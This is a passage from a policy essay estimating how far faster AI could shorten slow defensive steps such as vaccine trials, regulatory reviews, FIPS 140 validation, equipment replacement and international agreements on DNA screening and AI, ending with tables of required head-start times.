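| 24 February | Moderna ships the tested batch to the NIH | 17 |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives a dose | 21 |
| 27 July | Large trial begins | 133 |
| 30 November | Moderna requests emergency authorisation | 126 |
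| 18 December | US regulator authorises the vaccine | 18 |

Designing Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took two of the 342 days between the publication of the virus's genome and US emergency authorisation on 18 December 2020. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have brought authorisation forward by two days.

Moderna's vaccine took only two days to design because researchers had studied related coronaviruses for years. AI could help do the same groundwork for less familiar virus families, which might save far more than two days if a virus from one of them caused the next pandemic. AI might also find a vaccine that works after a single dose, whereas Moderna's needed two doses, 28 days apart.

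Trials took up most of the year, with 259 days between the first volunteer's injection and the request for authorisation. The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for an Unapproved Product Review Memorandum* (2020) describes the large trial, in which about 30,000 people received either the vaccine or a placebo. The FDA wanted a median follow-up of at least two months after the second dose, because harmful reactions to a vaccine generally start within six weeks and because officials wanted some confidence that protection wouldn't fade at once.

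By 25 November, 121 days after the trial began, the median follow-up after the second dose was nine weeks, so half the participants must have had their first dose by about 26 August. The 121 days were made up of roughly 30 days to recruit the first half of the participants, 28 days between doses and 63 days of follow-up. AI might have shortened recruitment, but not the other 91 days.

The trial also had to wait for people to fall ill. Its plan called for a final analysis after 151 cases of COVID-19. There were 95 by 7 November and 196 by 21 November, 11 of them in the vaccine group and 185 in the placebo group. Because the groups were about the same size, the vaccine's efficacy was roughly

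1 − 11/185 ≈ 94%

More than half of the cases came in the last two weeks, when infections in the US were rising fast. If the country had controlled the virus better, the trial would have taken longer. Nobody can run a trial of this kind for a disease that isn't spreading yet.

AI could have saved more time on paperwork than on design. The trial data reached a median of two months' follow-up on 21 November. If AI had prepared and reviewed the documents instantly, the FDA could have authorised the vaccine that day, 27 days earlier than it did. Designing the vaccine instantly as well would have raised the saving to 29 days, or 8.5% of the total time.

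People removed much of the usual delay for COVID-19 vaccines without AI. CEPI, an international partnership that funds vaccine development, compares them with earlier vaccines in *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022). Official review took less than a month instead of twelve, and the large trials took about four months instead of 26 to 48. Idle time between steps fell from about a year to less than three weeks. Governments paid for steps to run in parallel before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Pfizer did use AI to clean its trial data, and could lock the database 22 hours after the last entries instead of the usual three to six weeks.

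### The 100 Days Mission

The 100 Days Mission is an international plan to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. According to CEPI's *What will it take?*, a vaccine on that schedule would have arrived in April 2020, after about two million recorded COVID-19 cases instead of almost 70 million. Factories would still have needed months to make enough doses.

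By combining the best practices of 2020, CEPI estimates, developers could deliver a vaccine for a familiar type of virus in 250 to 300 days and still complete a large trial. Getting to 100 requires a different approach:

| Stage | Moderna in 2020 | 100-day plan | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome to first human dose | 65 days | 30 days | 35 |
| Trials in people | 259 days | 60 days | 199 |
| Application and review | 18 days | 10 days | 8 |
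| Total | 342 days | 100 days | 242 |

Researchers would save time at the start by developing and testing prototype vaccines for each dangerous family of viruses before any outbreak. They could then adapt one within days and start human trials alongside the animal studies, since they would already know a lot about the prototype's safety.

More than four fifths of the saving comes from shorter trials. Trial sites would be ready in advance, with plans that regulators had already approved. Above all, regulators would at first rely on signs of a strong immune response instead of waiting to count how many participants fall ill. Sarah Gilbert, who led the design of the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine, has said that 100 days is too short for large trials like those of 2020 (CEPI's *The Global Pandemic Preparedness Summit*). Those trials would continue after the first authorisation, which would cover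 only the people at highest risk.

A rough calculation explains this restriction. Suppose an elderly person has a 1% chance of dying from a new disease in the next two months, and there is an even chance that the vaccine halves this risk. Taking it now lowers the person's risk of death by 1 in 400 on average. If 3,000 people have already had the vaccine and it has killed none of them, the risk of dying from it is very probably below 1 in 1,000, so early use makes sense. A healthy 20-year-old with a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from the disease would lower their risk by only 1 in 400,000, and data from 3,000 people can't rule out a harm larger than that.

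The plan depends on immune markers, such as the level of a certain antibody, that reliably predict protection. AI could help substantially by finding markers that appear earlier or work for a whole family of viruses. The Ellison Institute and the University of Oxford are already using AI to look for markers in data from studies in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. CEPI thinks the computing methods are fairly mature and that the main obstacle is how little biologists know about immunity. Researchers would also have to test each marker against real cases of disease before regulators could trust it.

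Progress has been slow. The *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) from IPPS, the secretariat that monitors the mission, concludes that the target is "not yet achievable in many areas". Only three vaccine candidates for the diseases IPPS tracks had moved to a later stage of trials since its previous assessment. Research funding for the priority diseases, excluding COVID-19 and two diseases new to the list, fell by 29% in the 2024 financial year. In August 2025 the US government cancelled 22 projects, worth up to $500 million, on mRNA, the technology behind Moderna's vaccine.

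IPPS also found that regulators lack staff who can assess complex trials, especially in poorer countries. The World Health Organization, CEPI and several trial networks have made some progress by testing trial plans that regulators approve before an outbreak. But the mission needs money and staff between pandemics, and both have become scarcer.

### Medical devices and aircraft

The FDA doesn't usually review changes to medical devices that only strengthen security. Manufacturers sometimes tell hospitals that they can't issue a security patch without new FDA approval, but the agency calls this a myth. If a flaw poses an unacceptable risk to patients, FDA guidance calls for the manufacturer to tell customers within 30 days and fix the flaw within 60. Since 2023, US law has also required makers of new connected devices to submit a plan for patching them.

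A new device, or a change that could significantly affect safety or performance, needs review. For the most common type of application, the FDA and the industry have agreed on a target average of 112 days from submission to decision in the 2025 to 2027 financial years. A manufacturer can shorten later waits by asking the FDA to approve planned changes together with the original device. Once approved, those changes don't need another application.

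Aviation rules are stricter. Under the DO-178C standard, developers of software whose failure could cause a crash must meet 71 objectives. They must link every requirement to the code that implements it and to tests of that code, and show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. AI can write many of these tests and links, but a company that wants to rely on an AI tool's output without checking it must first show that the tool is reliable enough. A supplement to the standard accepts mathematical proofs in place of some tests, so making proofs easier to produce could also help.

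The Boeing 737 MAX is an extreme case of slow approval. Regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing said in May that it had finished correcting the flight-control software involved, but the FAA, the US aviation regulator, didn't let the aircraft fly again until November 2020. If AI had written the new software in an afternoon, it would have saved at most two of the 20 months. Much of the remaining time was useful. In June 2019, for example, FAA pilots using a simulator found another dangerous fault, and Boeing had to change the software again.

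Regulators can act much faster when an approved solution already exists. In November 2025, Airbus found that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight-control data in about 6,000 A320-family aircraft. The European regulator ordered airlines to fix the aircraft before carrying passengers again. For most of them, the fix was to reinstall an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours. Three days later, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix. Companies that keep an older approved version ready to install can therefore avoid the approval process in some emergencies.

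### The queue for cryptographic modules

US federal agencies that encrypt sensitive data must use modules validated under a standard called FIPS 140. A module is the part of a product that encrypts data or checks digital signatures. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and then officials at the standards agency NIST review the laboratory's report.

Lawlor (2025), who works for a testing laboratory, reported that in September 2025 NIST's validation programme had 236 modules at the official stage and another 243 still with the laboratories. He estimated that the programme had about 15 staff, and it had issued seven validations in August and September. At that rate, it would have needed more than five and a half years to clear the 236. In *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*, the market research company ABI Research put the wait before review began at close to two years.

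Small administrative rules make the queue worse. NIST's *Modules In Process List* explains that a laboratory has to pay a fee before review can start. During the government shutdown of October 2025, the reviewers counted as essential and kept working, but the staff who handled the fees did not. The developers of a module for the programming language Go had finished their tests but couldn't submit the report until they received a separate certificate for the module's source of random numbers, according to Geomys, the company that maintains the module.

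NIST hoped to clear its queue by mid-2026, but its list still contained 244 modules on 24 July (sec-certs, *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot*, 2026). Some of these were already under review or waiting for a laboratory to answer questions, so the list overstates the queue. SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May and expected it to be validated by the end of the year (Archer, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, 2026). SafeLogic sells the module, so its forecast may be optimistic. If seven months is now typical, NIST must be completing about 35 modules a month, ten times as many as in late summer 2025.

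Lighter checks probably account for part of any improvement. Lawlor said NIST planned narrower reviews for some modules, such as software at the lowest security level. It had already issued interim certificates in 2024 after a less rigorous review. These were valid for two years instead of five (atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*). NIST is also working with laboratories and vendors to automate parts of the process, and had a demonstration server running by May 2025 (atsec's *Updates on the ACMVP at ICMC 2026*).

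Hiring more reviewers might be the simplest way to shorten the queue. Another 15 at $200,000 each would cost $3 million a year, though they would need training first. Without them, AI could lengthen the queue by helping companies prepare more applications.

The queue can delay security fixes because a certificate covers a specific version of a module, and a patched version may need its own validation. NIST has a faster route for such patches, but until that review finishes, an agency may have to choose between a validated module with a known flaw and a patched one without a certificate. If AI finds many more flaws in encryption software, agencies will face this choice more often.

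### How regulators use AI

The FDA introduced an AI assistant called Elsa for its staff in June 2025. Officials said they were already using it to speed up reviews of trial plans and scientific evaluations. Commissioner Martin Makary quoted a reviewer who said they could now do two to three days' work in six minutes. Other employees told Regulatory Focus (2025) that Elsa sometimes gave wrong answers, though some found it accurate and helpful.

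In Makary's example, the task went at least 160 times faster, but this is one person's account of one task. If that task occurred once in a twelve-month review, the applicant would get a decision about 1% sooner. Reviews contain many such tasks, so the total gain could be much larger. To measure it, the FDA would need to compare how long similar applications take to get a decision with and without Elsa, and count the errors in both groups.

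*US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) reports that in 2026 the FDA launched Elsa 4.0, a new version of its AI tool, together with a data platform called HALO. Officials describe HALO as a single platform for the agency's data. Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* predicts that HALO could change how reviewers find and use information, and that companies will need to make their applications more consistent and easier to trace back to the original data.

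AI can also help several countries review the same product at once. CEPI is working with a platform called Accumulus Synergy on a trial with 19 regulators. Companies can submit one application to several regulators, and AI helps with translation. This could save a lot of repeated work, though each country would still make its own decision.

### Is most of the delay a choice?

The economist Alex Tabarrok has written of an "invisible graveyard" of people who die while a useful drug waits for approval. Officials are blamed if they approve something harmful, but hardly anyone notices the deaths that a delay causes, so officials have reason to be too cautious. The COVID-19 vaccines support this view, since most of the usual idle time and review time disappeared once governments treated them as urgent.

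Emergency powers helped by lowering the standard of evidence. For ordinary approval, a US manufacturer needs substantial evidence that its product works. In a declared emergency, the FDA can authorise a product if it is reasonable to believe that it may be effective, its benefits outweigh its risks, and no adequate approved alternative is available. In 2020, the FDA chose to ask for more than this minimum because millions of healthy people would take the vaccines. It wanted a large trial showing at least 50% efficacy, as well as the two months of follow-up.

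China and Russia required less trial evidence than the US before authorising COVID-19 vaccines. China authorised the Sinopharm vaccine for emergency use in July 2020, a week after its large trial began and 149 days before the US authorised Moderna's vaccine. Russia authorised Sputnik V in August, before its large trial had started. CEPI's researchers found no evident harm from these decisions.

Critics of haste reply that those governments were lucky, and that speed can reduce trust. The World Health Organization didn't list the Sinopharm vaccine for emergency use until May 2021, and in October 2022 it still hadn't listed Sputnik V. In early 2021, 62% of Russians told the Levada Center, an independent pollster, that they didn't want Sputnik V. They had other reasons for distrust, but the early approval can't have reassured them. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of US adults willing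 to take a COVID-19 vaccine fell from 72% in May 2020 to 51% in September, as people worried about political pressure on the FDA, then recovered to 60% in November. If a vaccine is 94% effective, raising uptake from 51% to 72% protects another fifth of the population, and a government could lose that much protection by saving a few weeks in a way that looks reckless.

Critics also point to the 1976 US vaccination campaign against swine flu, but a longer trial would probably not have prevented the harm it caused. About 45 million people received the vaccine for a pandemic that never came, and about one in 100,000 of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, because of it. A trial as large as Moderna's, with about 15,000 people in the vaccine group, would have only a 14% chance of including even one such case. Officials can detect such rare harms only by monitoring people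 after a product is in wide use. In April 2021, for example, US officials paused Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after six of its nearly seven million recipients developed a rare type of blood clot.

Regulators could therefore shorten queues, cut idle time between steps and approve trial plans in advance without losing evidence, as Tabarrok's side argues. But the cautious side is right that they still need weeks of follow-up after a dose, tests of each batch and independent checks on the manufacturer. The FAA, for example, left much of the original safety assessment of the 737 MAX to Boeing and missed how dangerous the plane's flight-control software was.

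The two sides still disagree about whether to authorise a vaccine based on immune markers alone. The right choice depends on how deadly the disease is and how well researchers have tested the markers, so it could differ from one outbreak to the next.

Emergency powers also help only where the law already provides them. Drug law does, but the rules on encryption are less flexible. Agencies could once waive the FIPS 140 requirement, but Congress removed that option in 2002. A government that wanted to install repaired encryption software everywhere within days might have to change the law first.

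## Agreement between countries

A government can protect its own hospitals and power grid without other countries' agreement. Other defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, fail if buyers can order from a country that doesn't take part. Agreements between countries usually take years. AI can draft and translate a treaty in minutes, but governments spend most of those years deciding whether they want one.

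### Which defences need other countries

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described an island where each farmer maintains a stretch of the sea wall. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so the least careful farmer determines how safe everyone is. Some defences resemble this wall, but many don't:

| Defence | If one country acts alone | Who else has to join |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening a power grid | Its own people are safer | Only neighbours on the same grid |
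| Repairing an open-source library | Everyone who installs the fix is safer | Nobody |
| Spotting new diseases early | It misses outbreaks that start abroad | Countries where outbreaks may start |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Dangerous buyers order from abroad | Nearly every country with suppliers |
| Limiting dangerous AI | Developers elsewhere carry on | At first, the few countries that build leading models or AI chips |

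Most work on software and equipment therefore needs no treaty. Limits on AI do need one, but perhaps between only a few governments. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) lists the US, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel as the six places that dominate the hardware supply chain outside China. The number of governments needed will grow as AI gets cheaper to build. No agreement can recall the copies of a model once its developer has published it for anyone to download.

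### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories buy synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order, and someone could order genetic material from a dangerous virus. To prevent this, some suppliers compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. The share of orders screened is probably much higher, because most large suppliers screen their orders.

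Suppliers that skip screening can be cheaper and faster, and they attract customers whom other suppliers would question. Zakaria and colleagues attribute the gaps in screening mostly to cost, unclear rules and governments that have never asked for it. Few suppliers object to screening on principle.

Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, propose that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% screened and each caught 90% of dangerous orders, a buyer who picked a supplier at random would still succeed 28% of the time, and one who knew which suppliers didn't screen would succeed every time. For this reason, Monrad and colleagues also want to make it hard to find out which suppliers might let an order through.

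Suppliers that have joined a screening scheme can still screen badly. In one test, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped fragments of the 1918 flu virus's genome to an invented organisation that had no laboratory. The 36 included 12 of the 13 tested members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the industry's screening group.

### How long agreement takes

Governments first have to accept that they should negotiate. They then agree on a text, sign it and ratify it, often after a vote in parliament. The agreement enters into force once enough of them have ratified it, and they don't have to comply until then.

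| Agreement | Getting to the decisive talks | Agreeing on a text | From text to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident warnings (1986) | 3 months | 2 months | 1 month |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | 18 years | 11 days | 2.5 months |
| Landmine ban (1997) | 4 years | 1 year | 1.5 years |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone (1987) | 12.5 years | 9 months | 15.5 months |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | 2 years | 5.5 years, if finished in May 2027 | Not begun |
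| Autonomous weapons | 13 years | Due by 2028 | Not begun |

The US and the Soviet Union took 18 years to reach their first nuclear agreement, the test ban. Zelikow and colleagues add that the two countries reached it only after the worst of their confrontation had passed. The final talks in Moscow lasted eleven days, so drafting the treaty instantly would have saved less than two weeks.

Talks on weapons that select and attack targets without human control have gone on for 13 years without producing a treaty. On 21 November 2026, after a week in Geneva, governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports, but they didn't commit to binding rules. The talks fall under a convention whose 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

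Disagreement between countries was the main obstacle in negotiations over autonomous weapons. *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (The News International, 2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the US, Russia and Israel opposed them. Brazil's ambassador complained that "diplomats are very slow," and negotiators spent hours of the last night on a handful of words. An AI could have suggested many alternative wordings in that time, but Russia and the US would still have wanted the freedom to develop such weapons.

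Some observers want willing countries to negotiate outside the convention, as they did for landmines. After talks under the convention failed to ban landmines in 1996, Canada invited governments to a separate process, and 122 countries signed a ban 14 months later. But the US, Russia and China never joined, and five European countries that border Russia have since decided to leave. A treaty on autonomous weapons could have the same weakness if the main military powers stayed out.

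The World Health Organization's members decided to negotiate the Pandemic Agreement in December 2021 and adopted its main text in May 2025, a year late. WHO says the agreement will be legally binding, but countries can't sign it yet because an annex is unfinished. Under the annex, countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic data, and would get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Governments missed their first deadline for the annex and now aim for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

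In September 2026, WHO member states were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, which laboratories would take part and whom an advisory group would report to. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. That month, Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) quoted one of the original negotiators on the danger of delay. By mid-November, a Brazilian ambassador reported considerable progress on both pathogen access and benefit sharing, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Even if the negotiators finish on time, 60 countries must then ratify the agreement.

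Governments can agree much faster after a shock. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. By 26 September, governments had adopted a treaty that requires them to warn each other of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries, and it took effect a month later. They could work from guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published the year before. The treaty also required little of them, since no country had to give up a reactor.

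### Why the ozone treaty was quick

CFCs, chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Scientists warned of this in 1974, but governments only began negotiating the Montreal Protocol in December 1986. They finished nine months later, and every country has since ratified it.

The US had a strong interest in acting. The economist Scott Barrett cites a government estimate from the time that the CFC cuts would cost the country $21 billion. The benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancers, would be about $1.4 trillion if it acted alone and $3.6 trillion if others joined. A few companies made most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes.

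The rules also penalized countries that stayed out, since members agreed to stop trading CFCs with them. The treaty could take effect with 11 ratifications, as long as those countries accounted for two thirds of the world's CFC use, so no single country could block it. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund that would grow from $160 million to $240 million if China and India joined. Members could also tighten the cuts by a vote, without ratifying a new treaty.

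Rich countries stopped almost all production of CFCs by 1996, and poorer ones had until 2010. Emissions of one CFC rose after 2012 because someone broke the ban, but scientists didn't report the rise until 2018. They later traced about half of it to eastern China, and emissions had fallen again by 2019.

DNA screening has much in common with protecting the ozone layer. It is cheap compared with a pandemic, large suppliers support it, and governments could restrict trade with countries that don't require it. Limits on AI are harder to agree on, because AI is far more valuable than the propellants in spray cans, gives military advantages and has no obvious substitute.

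### AI diplomacy in late 2026

Six countries signed the Paris Call on AI safety and security on 9 November 2026: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. In the text, published by the Government of the Netherlands as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

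The signers of the Paris Call promised ways to shut down AI systems, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. But they set no deadlines or common risk limits, and the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The French group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20, a forum of large economies, in 2027, according to *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (Libnanews, 2026).

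The US and China have moved more cautiously. In September, the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, called for AI to remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included Bessent's point, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

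On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A year is enough to write a treaty, since the Montreal Protocol took nine months, but it is probably too short for governments that don't yet agree on what the treaty should limit. Guterres had also wanted negotiations on autonomous weapons to start by the end of 2026, when he leaves office. An agreement to report AI accidents looks more realistic, because it would resemble the treaty that followed Chernobyl, and because the US and China already have a channel to build on.

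### What AI could shorten

AI can draft an agreement, translate it for every delegation and list where it conflicts with existing law. The Montreal Protocol took nine months to negotiate, and eliminating all of that time would have shortened the time from the first warning to entry into force by about 5%. AI might save more time by helping scientists establish the danger sooner, or by showing governments what each proposal would cost them.

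Computers have helped countries negotiate before. During the UN's law of the sea negotiations in the 1970s, governments disagreed about how much mining companies should pay to extract metals from the deep seabed. A team at MIT had built a computer model of a seabed mine's costs and profits. James Sebenius, who was in the US delegation, describes in *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* (1984) how delegates used the model to test each other's proposals and eventually agreed on payments. But a new US president, Ronald Reagan, objected to the seabed rules and refused to sign the treaty in 1982. It entered into force only in 1994, and the US still hasn't joined.

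Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. More than 5,700 people in Britain took part, mostly in groups of about five. Each person wrote an opinion on a political question, and a language model combined the opinions into a statement the whole group might support. Members criticised the statement, and the model revised it. Participants' views moved closer together, and they preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

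The human mediators in that experiment were other participants, not professional diplomats, and nobody had to give anything up by agreeing, as a government does when it accepts limits on its weapons. Delegates also can't simply change their minds, because they have instructions from ministers at home.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, an AI system that played 40 online games of Diplomacy, in which players with conflicting interests negotiate alliances and often betray them. Cicero scored more than twice the average of its 82 human opponents. It was good at winning for its own side, but that skill may not make agreements between rivals any easier.

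In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro and colleagues ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, which followed instructions written by competition entrants. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, while dominant agents were especially good at winning a larger share for themselves. Governments could use such agents to look for deals overnight. But governments would have to tell the agents the minimum terms they would accept, which they normally keep secret, and few would trust a rival country's model with that information.

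AI could help more with checking compliance. It could compare satellite images, trade records and air measurements, and might have noticed the illegal CFCs years earlier. It could also place test orders with DNA suppliers to check their screening. Better checks would make possible some agreements that governments now reject because they expect cheating. But AI can't inspect a laboratory that a government keeps closed. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons still has no inspection system, because talks on one collapsed in 2001 when the US rejected the draft.

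### Acting without a worldwide treaty

Zelikow and colleagues propose starting with a small coalition, built on existing cooperation between the US and Britain, to assess threats from AI and develop defences. A larger group of countries that supply AI chips and other hardware could then offer access to safe AI in return for safeguards, and China could join that group. The small coalition could start work without waiting for a global consensus, but it could not stop other countries from developing dangerous AI. Export controls also give such countries more reason to make their own chips.

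Industry standards can spread without any government's consent. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that the Chinese suppliers BGI and Tsingke belong to the industry's screening consortium and attest that they follow its rules, although China has no national policy on screening. An international technical standard for screening has existed since 2024, but neither it nor the consortium can force other companies to take part.

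A country that buys a large share of the world's synthetic DNA can put more pressure on foreign suppliers. The US accounts for 30% to 40% of purchases worldwide, and foreign suppliers have to meet its rules to sell there. Mehta and Hopkins think a screening requirement for the whole US market could make roughly half of all orders worldwide safer.

The US has so far adopted a narrower rule. Under a White House policy of 5 November 2026, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA, and verify their customers. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. Suppliers that sell to both publicly and privately funded laboratories may choose to screen all orders, but NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees.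 What about everyone else?* points out that nothing requires them to. An estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

This rule was slow even though no foreign government had to agree to it. The government's first guidance, in 2010, was voluntary. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a new policy within 90 days. It came out 15 months after that deadline and takes full effect in October 2027, 29 months after the order.

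Congress could extend screening to every supplier that sells in the US. NTI wants it to combine two existing bills and require binding rules within a year of passing the law. The European Union is considering a similar law, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue, and expects to adopt it in 2027. Together, the two laws could make screening normal for most large suppliers. A dangerous buyer could still look for a small supplier that sells in neither market, unless the US and the EU also blocked sales of DNA-making machines and chemicals to companies that don't screen.

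## How much head start the slow steps require

Defenders need a head start of about five months to secure software that its makers maintain and update centrally. They need more than two years to also secure industrial equipment, and more than four to protect against engineered disease. Faster AI would barely shorten these times. The available head start is probably between three months and a year, so defenders can finish only the software in time, unless they begin the slow steps early, persuade governments to waive some rules or protect fewer systems.

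### Three packages of work

The calculation combines durations from the earlier sections. The software package covers browsers, phones and cloud services, whose makers can send a fix to every user. The equipment package adds industrial controllers and embedded devices. The disease package adds a stockpile of masks and an international agreement to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

Each package consists of several strands of work that run at the same time, and the longest strand is the critical path.

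| Strand | Step | Months | Can AI shorten it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing software | Finding flaws and writing patches | 17 | Yes | Measured: 423 fixes at Firefox's 2025 pace |
| | Human review | 1 | No | Measured: Firefox, April 2026 |
| | Installation | 1.1 | No | Measured: Claude Code's switch to the new Bun |
| Rewriting software | Translating a large program | 12 | Yes | Sumner's estimate for Bun |
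| | Learning the program, testing, review | 3 | No | Assumed |
| | Installation | 1.1 | No | Measured: Claude Code's switch to the new Bun |
| Replacing equipment | Set-up and applications | 18.5 | Yes | Measured: US removal of Huawei and ZTE equipment |
| | Waiting for a yearly budget | 6 | No | Assumed |
| | Public tender | 3.2 | No | Measured: EU average, 2021 |
| | Supply and fitting | 18 | No | Measured: Huawei and ZTE removal, once fully funded |
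| Stockpiling masks | Budget and tender | 9.2 | No | 6 assumed, 3.2 measured |
| | Making 3.5 billion respirators | 37 | No | Calculated from 3M's US output in 2020 |
| Agreeing on DNA screening | Deciding to negotiate | 24 | No | Measured: Pandemic Agreement |
| | Agreeing on a text | 9 | Yes | Measured: Montreal Protocol |
| | Ratification | 15.5 | No | Measured: Montreal Protocol |
| | National rules taking effect | 11 | No | Scheduled: US screening policy |

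The table is based on assumptions that favour AI. The first is that AI can speed up all the set-up and paperwork of the Huawei and ZTE programme and all the negotiation over a treaty's text, although officials and delegates would still need time to decide. The second is that there are enough staff to start every strand at once. The table omits vaccines because developers can finish one only after the disease has appeared.

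### Where faster AI stops helping

This is how many months each package takes if AI does its share of the work at human speed, 10 times as fast, 100 times as fast or instantly:

| Package | Human speed | 10 times | 100 times | Instantly | Critical path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 19.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 4.1 | Repairing, then rewriting |
| Equipment | 45.7 | 29.1 | 27.4 | 27.2 | Replacing equipment |
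| Disease | 59.5 | 51.4 | 50.6 | 50.5 | Agreeing on DNA screening |

If AI makes the steps it can shorten ten times as fast, it saves 14 months on software, 17 on equipment and 8 on disease. Making those steps instant would save less than two more months in any package. Once AI is about 20 times as fast as people, any further speed-up saves less than a month in total. Mozilla and several Glasswing partners already find flaws 10 to 20 times as fast as before, so software defenders are close to the point where more speed saves little time.

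AI also changes the critical path of the software package. Without AI, finding and repairing flaws takes longest. Once AI is more than 2.5 times as fast as people, rewriting takes longer, because people still need three months to learn a program, improve its tests and review the result.

These times assume that programmes go fairly well. If a system depends on volunteers who clear their reports as slowly as those on Anthropic's dashboard, the software package takes about 47 months even with instant AI. The actual Huawei and ZTE programme would have taken 61.5 months even with instant paperwork. A utility that needs a large transformer would wait over 29 months for delivery alone, instead of 18 months for both supply and fitting.

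Packages with many strands are also likely to finish late. If ten strands each have an independent 80% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all ten do is 11%.

### Starting early, waiving rules and protecting less

Defenders can shorten the slow steps in three ways. The table assumes that AI does its share ten times as fast as people, and again gives the required head start in months:

| Change | Software | Equipment | Disease |
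|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 29.1 | 51.4 |
| Starting slow steps up to 12 months early | 3.8 | 17.1 | 39.4 |
| Emergency waivers | 4.4 | 21.2 | 38.3 |
| Protecting only the most important systems | 2.2 | 19.4 | 29 |
| All three | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2 |

An early start saves the most time when defenders spend it on steps that AI cannot shorten. Suppose a group of utilities starts replacing equipment a year before strong AI arrives. If it spends the year on paperwork, it saves only 1.2 months, because AI could later have done those 12 months of work in 1.2. If it spends the year securing its budget, agreeing on prices with suppliers and ordering standard parts, it saves the full 12 months.

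Ajeya Cotra's advice to work now on what AI will be worst at follows the same logic. She added on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI might become capable of frightening things before it is much help in defending against them. For example, a model could be able to design a dangerous virus while still being poor at running a mask factory. Software teams can also do slow work in advance, such as learning how old libraries behave and writing tests for them.

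The emergency waivers in the table would let owners install software within a week. Legislators would release money for equipment within two weeks, and buyers would use the EU's urgent procedure, which allows a contract after about 25 days. Countries would apply the DNA agreement before ratifying it. The agreement would then take about 36 months, and mask production would become the critical path.

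Protecting only the most important systems means rewriting parsers instead of whole programs, and replacing only the few controllers that could endanger people. For disease, it means providing reusable respirators for 55 million essential workers, which manufacturers might make within a year, and adopting a US screening rule instead of an international agreement. Along with these changes, officials would have to write the rule in the 90 days they originally had, not the 29 months the US needed.

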